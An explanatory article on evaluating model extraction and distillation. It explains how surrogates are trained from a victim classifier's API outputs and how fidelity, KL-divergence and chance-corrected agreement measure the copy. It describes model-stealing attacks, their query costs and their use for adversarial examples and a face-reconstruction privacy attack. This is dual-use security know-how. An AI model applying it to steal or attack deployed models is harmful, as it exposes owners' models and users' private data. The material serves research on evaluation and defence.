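# Fidelity and KL-divergence as measures of how closely a surrogate model copies a victim model

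## What it means to copy a model through its answers

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model trained to imitate another model, the victim, using only the victim's answers to queries. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. Engineers use a closely related method, distillation, to compress their own large models into smaller ones. Some papers call the victim the target, oracle or teacher, and the surrogate the substitute, clone or student.

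Researchers often judge such a copy by two numbers, fidelity and KL-divergence. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which both models give the same answer, right or wrong. KL-divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to the possible answers. Both numbers describe the models' behaviour on the inputs tested, not their internal workings. Whether a value is good depends on what the copy is for, because researchers have meant at least four different things by a successful copy.

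### How a surrogate is made

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. Its owner can keep its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) private but let outsiders send inputs and receive predictions, often for a fee. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported that Google's service set a minimum price of $0.50 per thousand queries.

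To copy the classifier, an outsider first collects inputs, which don't need correct labels. The outsider sends them to the victim, records its outputs, and trains a new model on the input-output pairs as if the outputs were correct. The new model can have a different architecture from the victim's. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, and 47 of those papers concern image classifiers.

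Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, used this procedure on a victim with 193 million parameters, an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. They took about 130,000 images from the public ImageNet collection, ignored the labels, and trained two surrogates on the victim's predictions instead. The larger surrogate learned more from these predictions than from the labels. It had the correct class among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% when the team trained the same network on ImageNet's labels for the same images.

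An outsider with plenty of unlabelled data can use far fewer queries. On SVHN, a set of small images of digits, Jagielski and colleagues sent the victim only 250 images and used the remaining 73,000 in training without labels. The surrogate classified 95.8% of test images correctly, against 97.4% for the victim.

### What the victim returns

A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

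pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This set of probabilities for one input is the model's output distribution. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits carry slightly more information than the distribution.

How much of this an outsider sees depends on the service. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of access:

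- the top label only
- the top label with its score
- the labels and scores of the k highest-scoring classes
- the scores of all classes
- the raw logits

Some services also explain their predictions, and those explanations leak information too. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) built surrogates using counterfactuals, which are slightly altered inputs that receive a different answer.

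The level of access to the victim model matters for judging a copy as well as for making one. Top labels are enough to compute fidelity, but computing KL-divergence requires the victim's probabilities.

How much the extra detail helps in copying a model varies widely. It helps greatly with logistic regression, a simple two-class model that takes a weighted sum of d input features, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. Anyone who sees that probability can reverse the conversion to get one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With d + 1 suitable queries, there are enough equations to solve for all the unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only 41 queries on average. When they hid the probabilities and used labels alone, their attacks on multiclass models and neural networks took up to 100 times as many queries. In the ImageNet experiment, however,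 the larger surrogate learned as well from the victim's five highest scores, out of a thousand classes, as from the full distribution (85.0% against 84.8%).

The idea of learning from probabilities as well as labels comes from distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues named in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). According to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), their main observation was that even the tiny probabilities carry knowledge in their relative sizes. For example, a network might give a photo of a cat a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a lynx and a one-in-a-million chance of being a lorry. The difference between those probabilities shows something about how the network groups the classes, which the label "cat" alone would not show.

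Differences that small have little influence on training, so Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A higher temperature flattens the distribution but keeps the classes in the same order. At T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 yield roughly 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The small model uses the same high temperature during training and T = 1 afterwards. An outsider who sees only probabilities can get the same effect by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Jagielski and colleagues used this method to apply a temperature of 1.5 to their victim's answers.

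Distillation and model extraction therefore share many of their methods. Unlike extraction, distillation normally assumes access to the teacher's internals and its original training data. Oliynyk and colleagues note that distillation can also be used to steal a model when the student learns only from a finished teacher's outputs.

### Four goals, from strictest to loosest

Jagielski and colleagues sort the possible aims of a copy by how much they demand.

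The strictest kind of copy is exact, with the same architecture and the same weights as the victim model. Queries alone cannot show that a surrogate has the same weights, because many different sets of weights produce identical outputs.

The next standard is functional equivalence, which requires the surrogate's output to equal the victim's on every possible input. This is the closest match that can be achieved from inputs and outputs alone. It is still very demanding, because a fairly small network can return zero everywhere except in a tiny pocket of its input space, as a construction in the same paper shows. If each input feature can take p values, the pocket can be as small as one part in pᵏ for a network of width 3k. With 256 values per feature and k = 10, that is about one input in 10²⁴. Until a query lands in the pocket, the network looks exactly like one that always returns zero.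 Jagielski and colleagues did achieve functional equivalence for networks with a single hidden layer, but they solved for the weights from high-precision logits instead of training a surrogate on the victim's answers.

Fidelity considers only inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, rather than every possible input. The goal is to maximise the probability that the surrogate's and victim's outputs are similar on such an input. This definition leaves open which distribution to use and what counts as similar. Jagielski and colleagues count two outputs as similar when their top labels match, which is the ordinary meaning of fidelity, and leave other comparisons to future work. A functionally equivalent surrogate scores 1 whichever distribution and similarity measure are used.

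The loosest goal is task accuracy, the probability that the surrogate's top label is correct. The victim's answers help train the surrogate, but task accuracy compares the surrogate's labels only with the correct ones.

High fidelity limits how far a surrogate's accuracy can differ from the victim's. If the two models agree on 95% of a set of inputs, their accuracies on that set can differ by at most five percentage points, because they are right or wrong together wherever they agree. Similar accuracy guarantees much less about fidelity, because two equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different inputs.

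### When the victim is wrong

Fidelity and accuracy would be the same if the victim never made mistakes, but real victims do, so the two goals differ. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) illustrate this in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* with a drawing of red crosses and blue dots that a classifier has to separate with a line. The blue line is the victim's decision boundary, which leaves two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A green line runs at a slightly different angle but splits the points the same way, including the four errors. An orange line classifies every point correctly.

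The green surrogate has perfect fidelity on these points and the orange one has perfect accuracy. No line could have both, because on each of the four points the victim misclassifies, a surrogate must either repeat the error or disagree with the victim. For the same reason, a surrogate that classifies every input correctly will agree with a 90% accurate victim on exactly 90% of inputs. Perfect fidelity on these points does not make the green surrogate functionally equivalent to the victim, because the two would give different answers for a new point between the green line and the victim's blue line.

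Which surrogate is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to stop paying for a service needs correct answers, not the victim's errors. Jagielski and Papernot call this a theft motive, and the orange line suits it better. Distillation usually prioritises correct answers too. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton and colleagues remark that the small model typically cannot match its teacher exactly, and that erring towards the correct answer is helpful.

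Somebody who wants to study the victim through a surrogate needs one that matches the victim's answers, errors included. In security work this is the reconnaissance motive. An attacker might use the surrogate to find adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a model misclassify them, hoping that they also fool the victim. Such examples transfer better if the two models behave alike. Tramèr and colleagues used a surrogate to attack privacy. Their victim recognised the faces of 40 people, and an existing attack could reconstruct those faces by querying the victim around 800,000 times. They used 41,216 queries to extract a very close surrogate, ran the reconstruction on that, and recovered all 40 faces.

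### Where the word "fidelity" comes from

The term *fidelity* predates model extraction and comes from attempts in the 1990s to make neural networks readable by extracting rules from them. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, defined it as the ability of the rules to mimic the behaviour of the network they came from. One of their test problems was to find splice junctions, the boundaries in a DNA sequence between the parts that a cell keeps and the parts that it cuts out. On the training examples, their rules agreed with the network 93% of the time. They also reported that the probability of agreement was 0.95 when the network was right but only 0.31 when it was wrong.

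*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presents Trepan, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree from the answers. The tree is in effect a surrogate. The paper defines fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way, a measure still in use today. Craven's thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), gives two reasons for using held-out test examples: the estimate is unbiased, and each kind of input counts as often as it really occurs.

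Trepan's fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% over four data sets. Two of them make an instructive pair:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

In both cases the tree is about three points less accurate than the network, but the promoter tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. The heart-disease tree repeated about nine in ten of the network's mistakes, and the promoter tree about four in ten. These shares can be calculated from the table because both tasks have only two classes, so two models that are both wrong on an example must agree. The heart-disease tree is a much better copy, though the accuracies alone don't show this.

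Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called the conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argued that researchers were confusing two aims. Zhou recommended that researchers who want an accurate and readable system drop fidelity from the evaluation, and that those who want to understand the network drop accuracy. For the second aim, rules that outperform the network are undesirable because they misdescribe how it works. This is close to the later distinction between theft and reconnaissance. The fidelity measure also carried over to surrogates. Aïvodji and colleagues define a surrogate's fidelity as its accuracy relative to the victim over a "reference set" of inputs, and cite earlier work on approximating black-box models with decision trees.

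In an older extraction paper, Tramèr and colleagues use "fidelity" in their abstract but define "extraction accuracy", which is 1 minus the average disagreement between surrogate and victim. They compute it separately on test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. To compare probabilities, they use the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, where others would use KL-divergence. They also warn in a footnote that a surrogate may predict the true labels better than the victim and still match the victim poorly. The accuracy of more than 99.9% they report for their copies of small neural networks therefore measures agreement with the victim, and the copies may be wrong as often as the originals.

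## Choosing the test inputs and computing fidelity

For a reference set of N inputs x₁ to x_N, with f(x) for the victim's top answer and g(x) for the surrogate's, the formula for fidelity is:

Fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use the same formula and call it "average top-1 agreement". Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, describe it as the surrogate's accuracy when the victim's answers are used as the correct labels, so any software that computes accuracy can also compute fidelity.

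Here is an invented example with ten photos and three classes:

| Photo | Correct answer | Victim | Surrogate | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | yes |
| 2 | cat | dog | dog | yes |
| 3 | cat | cat | dog | no |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | yes |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog | yes |
| 6 | dog | cat | cat | yes |
| 7 | dog | cat | dog | no |
| 8 | lorry | lorry | lorry | yes |
| 9 | lorry | lorry | lorry | yes |
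| 10 | lorry | dog | cat | no |

The models agree on seven photos, so fidelity is 70%, although each model is right on only six. Their shared mistakes on photos 2 and 6 count as matches. They give different wrong answers on photo 10, which counts as a disagreement.

Fidelity can be calculated without the correct answers, so the test inputs don't need labels. Labels are still useful, because they show how often the surrogate matches the victim when the victim is right and when it is wrong. In this example, the surrogate matches the victim on five of the six photos that the victim gets right, but on only two of the four that it gets wrong.

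### Which inputs to use

The formula averages over the inputs the evaluator chooses, so a fidelity score depends on the test inputs as well as the two models. Jagielski and colleagues base the choice of inputs on the surrogate's purpose. If the surrogate should repeat the victim's usual successes and mistakes, the natural choice is data like the victim's own. If outliers are kept, the same data also suit membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Slightly altered inputs are more relevant for crafting adversarial examples.

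Most evaluators use held-out examples from the same source as the victim's training data. The resulting fidelity score can mislead when the surrogate will be used on a different mix of inputs. Suppose two models agree on 95% of common cases and 70% of rare ones. On a test set with 10% rare cases, fidelity is 92.5%. In a clinic where 40% of cases are rare, it falls to 85% with no change in either model. Evaluators who know where the surrogate will be used should therefore sample test inputs from there.

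In uniform sampling, the evaluator draws each feature at random from its full range, without using real data. For images, this produces something like television static. The evaluator does this to estimate agreement over the whole input space, including regions where real data rarely fall.

A decision tree sends each input through a series of questions until it reaches an answer, and some branches may handle very few real cases. A copy can have high fidelity on natural test data and still miss branches that no test input reaches, as Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit model explanations. If one real case in 5,000 follows a branch, a test set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no such case. For claims to have recovered the victim's whole function, they prefer uniform sampling. They cite *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna,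 Ferry and Vidal, 2025), which measured fidelity on 3,000 uniformly sampled inputs as well as on test data.

Uniform inputs can also miss a small region, as with the network that returns zero almost everywhere. If a branch applies only when five features each fall within a particular tenth of their range, it covers 1/100,000 of the input space, and 3,000 uniform inputs have about a 3% chance of reaching it.

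Fidelity can be lower on test data than on uniform inputs, or the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues copied public decision trees by changing one feature at a time and tracking which leaf each input reached. Their copy of a spam filter agreed with the original on 100.00% of uniform inputs but on only 87.20% of test emails. The regions where the copy was wrong must have filled almost none of the input space, but about one in eight test emails fell in them. Their copy of a tree trained on a survey about steak agreed with the original on 92.45% of test data but on only 86.40% of uniform inputs.

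The choice can also change how much better one copying method looks than another. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, compared their method with the earlier one of Aïvodji and colleagues, allowing 400 queries to each. These are their average fidelities for surrogates with the victim's architecture:

| Data | Method | Test data | Uniform inputs |
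|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | earlier | 91% | 84% |
| Adult income | new | 94% | 91% |
| Credit-card default | earlier | 89% | 95% |
| Credit-card default | new | 99% | 96% |

On the credit-card data, the new method is ahead by ten points on test data and by one point on uniform inputs. On the income data, the larger gain is on uniform inputs. When Khouna and colleagues copied random forests (groups of decision trees that vote), they found much smaller differences between the two reference sets, at most two points. But nearly all the copies had almost perfect fidelity, which left little room for a gap.

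Uniform sampling also has a mathematical advantage, because fidelity then equals the share of the input space, by volume, on which the models agree. Dissanayake and Dutta use this to prove how fast a copy improves with more queries when the victim has two classes and a smooth, convex decision boundary. They build the copy from n counterfactuals, each as close as possible to the input it was made from. With d features, the expected disagreement shrinks at a rate of n^(−2/(d−1)). At that rate, halving the disagreement takes twice as many queries with three features and about a thousand times as many with 21.

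Adversarial inputs test agreement near the victim's decision boundary, where small changes alter its answer. A common way to make them is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the model's error on the input x, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel to increase that error. Calculating the gradient for the victim requires access to its parameters. Someone without that access can make the examples on the surrogate and check whether they also fool the victim, but this measures transferability, not fidelity. Among papers that reported transferability, Oliynyk and colleagues found 12, with maximum changes ranging from 0.01 to 0.9. They warn that the size of the change can affect the score more than the copying method does, because larger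 changes generally make transfer easier. Evaluators who report results on adversarial inputs should therefore state how they made the inputs, on which model, and with what ε.

### One experiment, three reference sets

Jagielski and colleagues compared test data, adversarial inputs and uniform inputs in an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. To find out how closely a trained surrogate could match its victim under very favourable conditions, they assumed an outsider who knew exactly how the victim was trained.

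Even with those details, chance affects the result. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random batches, and graphics processors introduce small variations. The team queried the victim once to label a data set and trained surrogates on those labels. They fixed the starting weights and the batch order to match the victim's, fixed only one of them, or fixed neither. They repeated each run ten times and measured agreement among the resulting models. When two surrogates trained on the same labels disagree, at least one of their predictions must depend on chance in the training, so the team treated the measured agreement as a limit on fidelity.

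The adversarial inputs were test images altered by FGSM, using the victim's gradients and an ε of 25/255, about a tenth of the brightness range. The results were:

| Reference set | Both fixed | Only batch order fixed | Only starting weights fixed | Neither fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial inputs | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniform inputs | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

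When neither source of randomness is fixed, agreement is 93.4% on test data, 67.1% on adversarial inputs and 60.2% on uniform inputs, even though only the reference set differs. Agreement on test data also shows little of the effect of randomness. Fixing both sources raises agreement by 0.3 points on test data, 6.5 on adversarial inputs and 5.5 on uniform inputs.

The team advises interpreting the test-data figures in light of the models' accuracy of about 90%, since accurate models often agree even without copying. They also found that agreement was easiest on the most typical examples of each class. A reference set of clear, typical pictures would therefore give a higher fidelity than one that also includes unusual ones.

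Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an outsider with the victim's exact training set could not exceed a fidelity of about 93.4% on the test data. That limit is specific to this task and training method. Stanton and colleagues reached more than 99% on the MNIST handwritten digits by training a small network on the answers of another of the same design. Their victim had learned from only 200 images and was about 85% accurate, while the surrogate learned from the victim's answers to the full 60,000 training images and many additional ones. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of colour photographs with 100 classes, larger networks fell far short of 99%, even with extra artificial images. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested networks trained to copy others of the same design, on several data sets and with varying amounts of data, and fidelity was always below 100%.

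### How many inputs

A reference set is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different fidelity. If the inputs are independent random draws, the standard error of a measured fidelity F on N inputs is approximately:

√(F(1 − F) / N)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a fidelity of 87%, the margins are:

| Inputs | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 6.6 points |
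| 1,000 | ± 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | ± 0.7 points |

With 1,000 inputs, a measured fidelity of 87% is compatible with a true fidelity of about 85% to 89%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that 10,000 uniformly sampled inputs were enough for stable estimates with their models.

The formula relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small samples. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, advises against intervals based on this approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred test items. The approximation also fails when agreement is close to 100%. In either case, a Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, is safer.

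Related test inputs provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 1,000 test images are 100 photographs, each cropped in ten ways. If the models either agree on all ten crops of a photograph or disagree on all ten, the set is equivalent to only 100 independent inputs, and the margin of error is 6.6 points, not 2.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found the same problem in language-model tests with several questions about one text. Standard errors that accounted for the grouping were up to slightly more than three times as large as those that ignored it. Miller recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions beside each score, which would also suit fidelity.

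When comparing two surrogates, it helps to keep the result for each input as well as the totals. Suppose surrogate A has a fidelity of 87% and surrogate B 89% on the same 1,000 inputs. If the results are treated as separate samples, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so it could be chance. But if only B matches the victim on 50 inputs, only A matches it on 30, and they have the same result on the rest, comparing them input by input reduces the margin to about 1.7 points, and B's lead is probably real. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, likewise treats an evaluation as a table of items instead of a pair of totals.

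None of these margins covers the variation between training runs. In Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments, the earlier method averaged 89% on the credit-card test data, with a spread of 8.9 points. A larger reference set gives a more precise estimate of one surrogate's fidelity, but the evaluator has to train several surrogates to judge the method.

### Inputs the models have already seen

A surrogate may match the victim on the surrogate's training inputs because it has memorised the victim's answers. Khaled and colleagues therefore measured agreement on held-out images that neither model had seen during training. The images should be new to the victim too, because a model usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training data. A test on that data would include few of the errors that a faithful copy has to reproduce.

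A modest overlap between the reference inputs and the surrogate's training data can noticeably inflate measured fidelity. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reference inputs were also in the training data, and the surrogate matches the victim on all of them. If it matches the victim on 85% of the other 800, the measured fidelity is 88%.

Overlap is easy to miss when the surrogate starts from a pre-trained model, because the evaluator may not know what data that model was trained on. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, only 18 stated whether the surrogate started from scratch or from pre-trained weights. They advise checking for unintended overlap between the outsider's data and the victim's training and test data.

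Fidelity on the training inputs is still useful as a separate figure, which Stanton and colleagues use to distinguish two causes of a poor copy. If the surrogate matches the victim on the training inputs but not on new ones, the training inputs were too few or too narrow to show how the victim behaves elsewhere. If it doesn't match even on the training inputs, the training failed to fit the victim's answers, and collecting more of them may not help much.

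### When the victim's answers vary

A language model on a company's servers may give different answers to the same input, even at a temperature of 0, the setting at which it should always choose its most probable output, whereas an image classifier on a local computer normally gives the same answer every time. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) put the same multiple-choice questions to five models ten times each, with the temperature at 0 and the random seed fixed. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions.

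Some of the causes lie outside the user's control. *Dating the Model* (2026) lists the processor type, the numerical precision and the number of requests the server handles together. Another cause is the current date, which can appear in the hidden instructions sent with each question. *Dating the Model* held the date fixed and got identical outputs from its model across repeated runs. Atil and colleagues also got identical results when they ran a small model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations.

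Before measuring fidelity, an evaluator should run the reference set through the victim at least twice and calculate how often its answers match. Let v_k be the probability that the victim gives answer k to a particular input. Two answers to that input match with probability Σ v_k², summed over the possible answers. If the victim answers "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20%, two answers match 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A surrogate that always answers "A" matches a single victim response 80% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. A perfect copy that varied just as the victim does would match only 68% of the time.

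The number of repetitions also matters. For the same input, ten answers in a row are identical only 11% of the time. The ten-run figures from Atil and colleagues are therefore much stricter than agreement between two queries. Fidelity compares one answer with another, so it should be compared with the two-query figure. If two queries to the victim give the same answer on 88% of inputs, a surrogate with 87% fidelity matches the victim about as often as a second query would. If the two queries agree on 99% of inputs, the same surrogate falls 12 percentage points short.

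Querying the victim several times and using its most frequent answer can reduce the noise. Removing the inputs with unstable answers is riskier. Atil and colleagues found that, when the prompt included worked examples, answers were more stable on tasks where accuracy was higher. The unstable inputs are probably the harder ones, so a reference set without them would make the surrogate seem closer to the victim than it is.

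A victim can also change because its owner updates it. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. A surrogate trained on the March answers and tested against the June ones could score badly even if it had copied the March model well. To detect such a change, an evaluator can record the date of every query and repeat some of the early ones at the end.

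### What published attacks report

These choices make fidelity figures from different papers hard to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues checked whether the 47 papers they reviewed reported accuracy, fidelity and transferability, and found that no measure appeared in every paper. Accuracy was the most common, and many papers didn't report fidelity at all.

The review argues that attacks can be compared fairly only if they assume the attacker has the same knowledge. It sorts attacks by the data available to the attacker, the kind of output the victim returns, and whether the surrogate and victim share an architecture, which gives 24 combinations. No combination has more than 11 papers, less than a quarter of the total, and a quarter of the combinations have none.

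Two results on the SVHN digits show how much this knowledge matters. Jagielski and colleagues reached a fidelity of 96.4% with their 250 queries, whereas Khaled and colleagues reached 84.8% with 50,000. But Jagielski's outsider also had the rest of the victim's training images, unlabelled, while Khaled's had only general photographs from ImageNet, shrunk to the right size. The two fidelities are therefore little help in judging which attack is better.

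Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity, along with the victim's accuracy. If a data set has a standard test set, researchers should leave it whole, since using part of it for the attack makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. They should also state how many queries they used, ideally including any used to check the surrogate during training.

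Oksuz and colleagues also ask for a curve of fidelity against the number of queries. The SVHN experiment by Khaled and colleagues shows why this is useful. Fidelity was 57.5% after 15,000 queries, 72.0% after 25,000 and 84.8% after 50,000. It was still rising steeply at the end, so the final figure depends heavily on the query budget the team chose.

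## How much agreement to expect with and without copying

A fidelity of 87% is hard to interpret by itself, because two accurate models agree on most inputs even if neither was copied from the other, and a surrogate trained under very good conditions usually still falls short of 100%. An evaluator therefore needs a floor, the agreement expected without copying, and a ceiling, the agreement the best achievable copy would reach.

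### The limits that accuracy sets

The accuracies of the two models restrict how often they can agree. Let a be the victim's accuracy and b the surrogate's. At least one of them is wrong on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the inputs. On the rest, a share of at least a + b − 1, both are right and so they agree. As noted earlier, their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, so they disagree on at least |a − b|. Fidelity F therefore lies between two limits:

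a + b − 1 ≤ F ≤ 1 − |a − b|

If a + b is less than 1, the lower limit is 0.

Stanton and colleagues use these limits to show how fidelity can mislead. They imagine three independently trained models, none copied from another, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. Judged by fidelity alone, the 75% model therefore always looks like a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model does.

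### Agreement when errors are independent

Between the limits, the simplest estimate assumes that the models make their errors independently, so that knowing whether one is right says nothing about the other. Both are then right on a share ab of the inputs and both wrong on (1 − a)(1 − b). If there are K classes and each wrong answer is equally likely, two wrong models pick the same class with probability 1/(K − 1). The expected agreement E is:

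E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1)

For two models that are 90% accurate on ten classes, this gives 0.81 + 0.01/9, or about 81%. Other accuracies give these values, again with ten classes:

| Accuracy of both models | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 37.8% |
| 70% | 40% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 60% | 64.4% |
| 90% | 80% | 81.1% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.3% |

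A fidelity of 87% is 37 points above this estimate for two models at 70% accuracy, but only six points above it for two at 90%. Two models at 95% accuracy always agree more than 87% of the time. The number of classes matters little when accuracy is high, because the models are rarely both wrong. With two classes instead of ten, the estimate for 90% accuracy rises only from 81% to 82%.

### Correcting fidelity for chance

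Chance-corrected agreement expresses the excess over E as a share of the largest excess possible:

(F − E) / (1 − E)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement that independent errors would produce, and negative for anything less. It separates two decision trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted from neural networks much more sharply than fidelity does. The heart-disease tree had a fidelity of 94.1% and scores 0.79, while the promoter tree had a fidelity of 85.7% and scores only 0.27.

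The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 inputs, ten classes and two models at 90% accuracy, a fidelity of 87% has a margin of error of 2.1 points, while the corrected score of 0.31 has a margin of about 0.11. The corrected score also can't reach 1 if the two models' accuracies differ. A 90% accurate surrogate can match a 95% accurate victim on at most 95% of inputs, which limits its corrected score to about 0.65.

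The best-known version of this correction is error consistency. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed it to find out whether image classifiers and people misjudge the same pictures. The calculation has three steps:

1. Count the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. This is the observed overlap.
2. Calculate the overlap expected from independent errors, ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).
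3. Subtract the expected overlap from the observed overlap and divide by 1 minus the expected overlap.

In the ten-photo example from the previous section, both models are right on five photos and both wrong on three, so the observed overlap is 80%. Each model is right on six photos, so the expected overlap is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. Error consistency is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), about 0.58.

Error consistency counts photo 10 as an agreement because both models were wrong, even though they gave different wrong answers. A measure of copying should count it as a disagreement.

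Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fixed this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), designed for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. CAPA counts two wrong answers as a match only if they are the same, and it uses the models' probabilities instead of just their top answers. The steps are:

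1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This is the chance that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. For each model, find the average probability it gives to the correct option. Use these averages in place of a and b in the formula for E, and average 1/(K − 1) over the questions if they have different numbers of options.
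3. Apply the same correction as before.

An evaluator who has only the models' top answers can give each a probability of 1. For the ten photos, the observed agreement is then 70% and the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/2, or 44%. CAPA is about 0.46, lower than the error consistency of 0.58 because photo 10 now counts as a disagreement.

When CAPA is computed from full probabilities, it can give a perfect copy a score of 0. Suppose a victim always gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of three wrong ones, and a surrogate reproduces those probabilities exactly. The observed agreement is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so the score is 0. CAPA measures how far the models' mistakes coincide, so an evaluator who wants to know whether their probabilities match needs KL-divergence. However, Goel and colleagues point out that KL-divergence does not adjust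 for accuracy.

### Why unrelated models agree more than this

Real models violate the independence assumption even when they have no connection to each other, partly because some inputs are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that "excess" agreement depends on the baseline chosen, and that two models can agree more than the independence formula predicts simply because both succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones.

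Suppose two models classify images into ten classes. Both are always right on the easy 80% of images, and each is right half the time on the hard 20%, so each is 90% accurate overall. If their errors on the hard images are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they agree on 85.6% of all images. They would agree on only 81.1% if their errors were independent across all images. Now suppose that each hard image has one tempting wrong answer, such as "wolf" for a husky, and that both models choose it whenever they are wrong. Agreement rises to 90% without any copying.

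*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 standard ImageNet classifiers, or 2,145 pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. Those averages correspond to an error consistency of about 0.6, even though none of the models was built as a copy of another.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) measured how often the weaker of two models is right where the stronger one is wrong, using the same collection of 66 classifiers. For independent models with accuracies of 70% and 80%, this would happen on 14% of images. It happened on less than 9% for every pair in the collection and less than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs, so images that a strong classifier gets wrong are usually misclassified by a weaker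 one too.

Images that many classifiers find hard aren't always hard for people. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 classifiers and human volunteers on altered pictures, including line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the classifiers' errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were. Consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed images. All the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which may explain part of the similarity between their errors.

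Language models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models from two public leaderboards, using only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. This removes the agreement that comes from both being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
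|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

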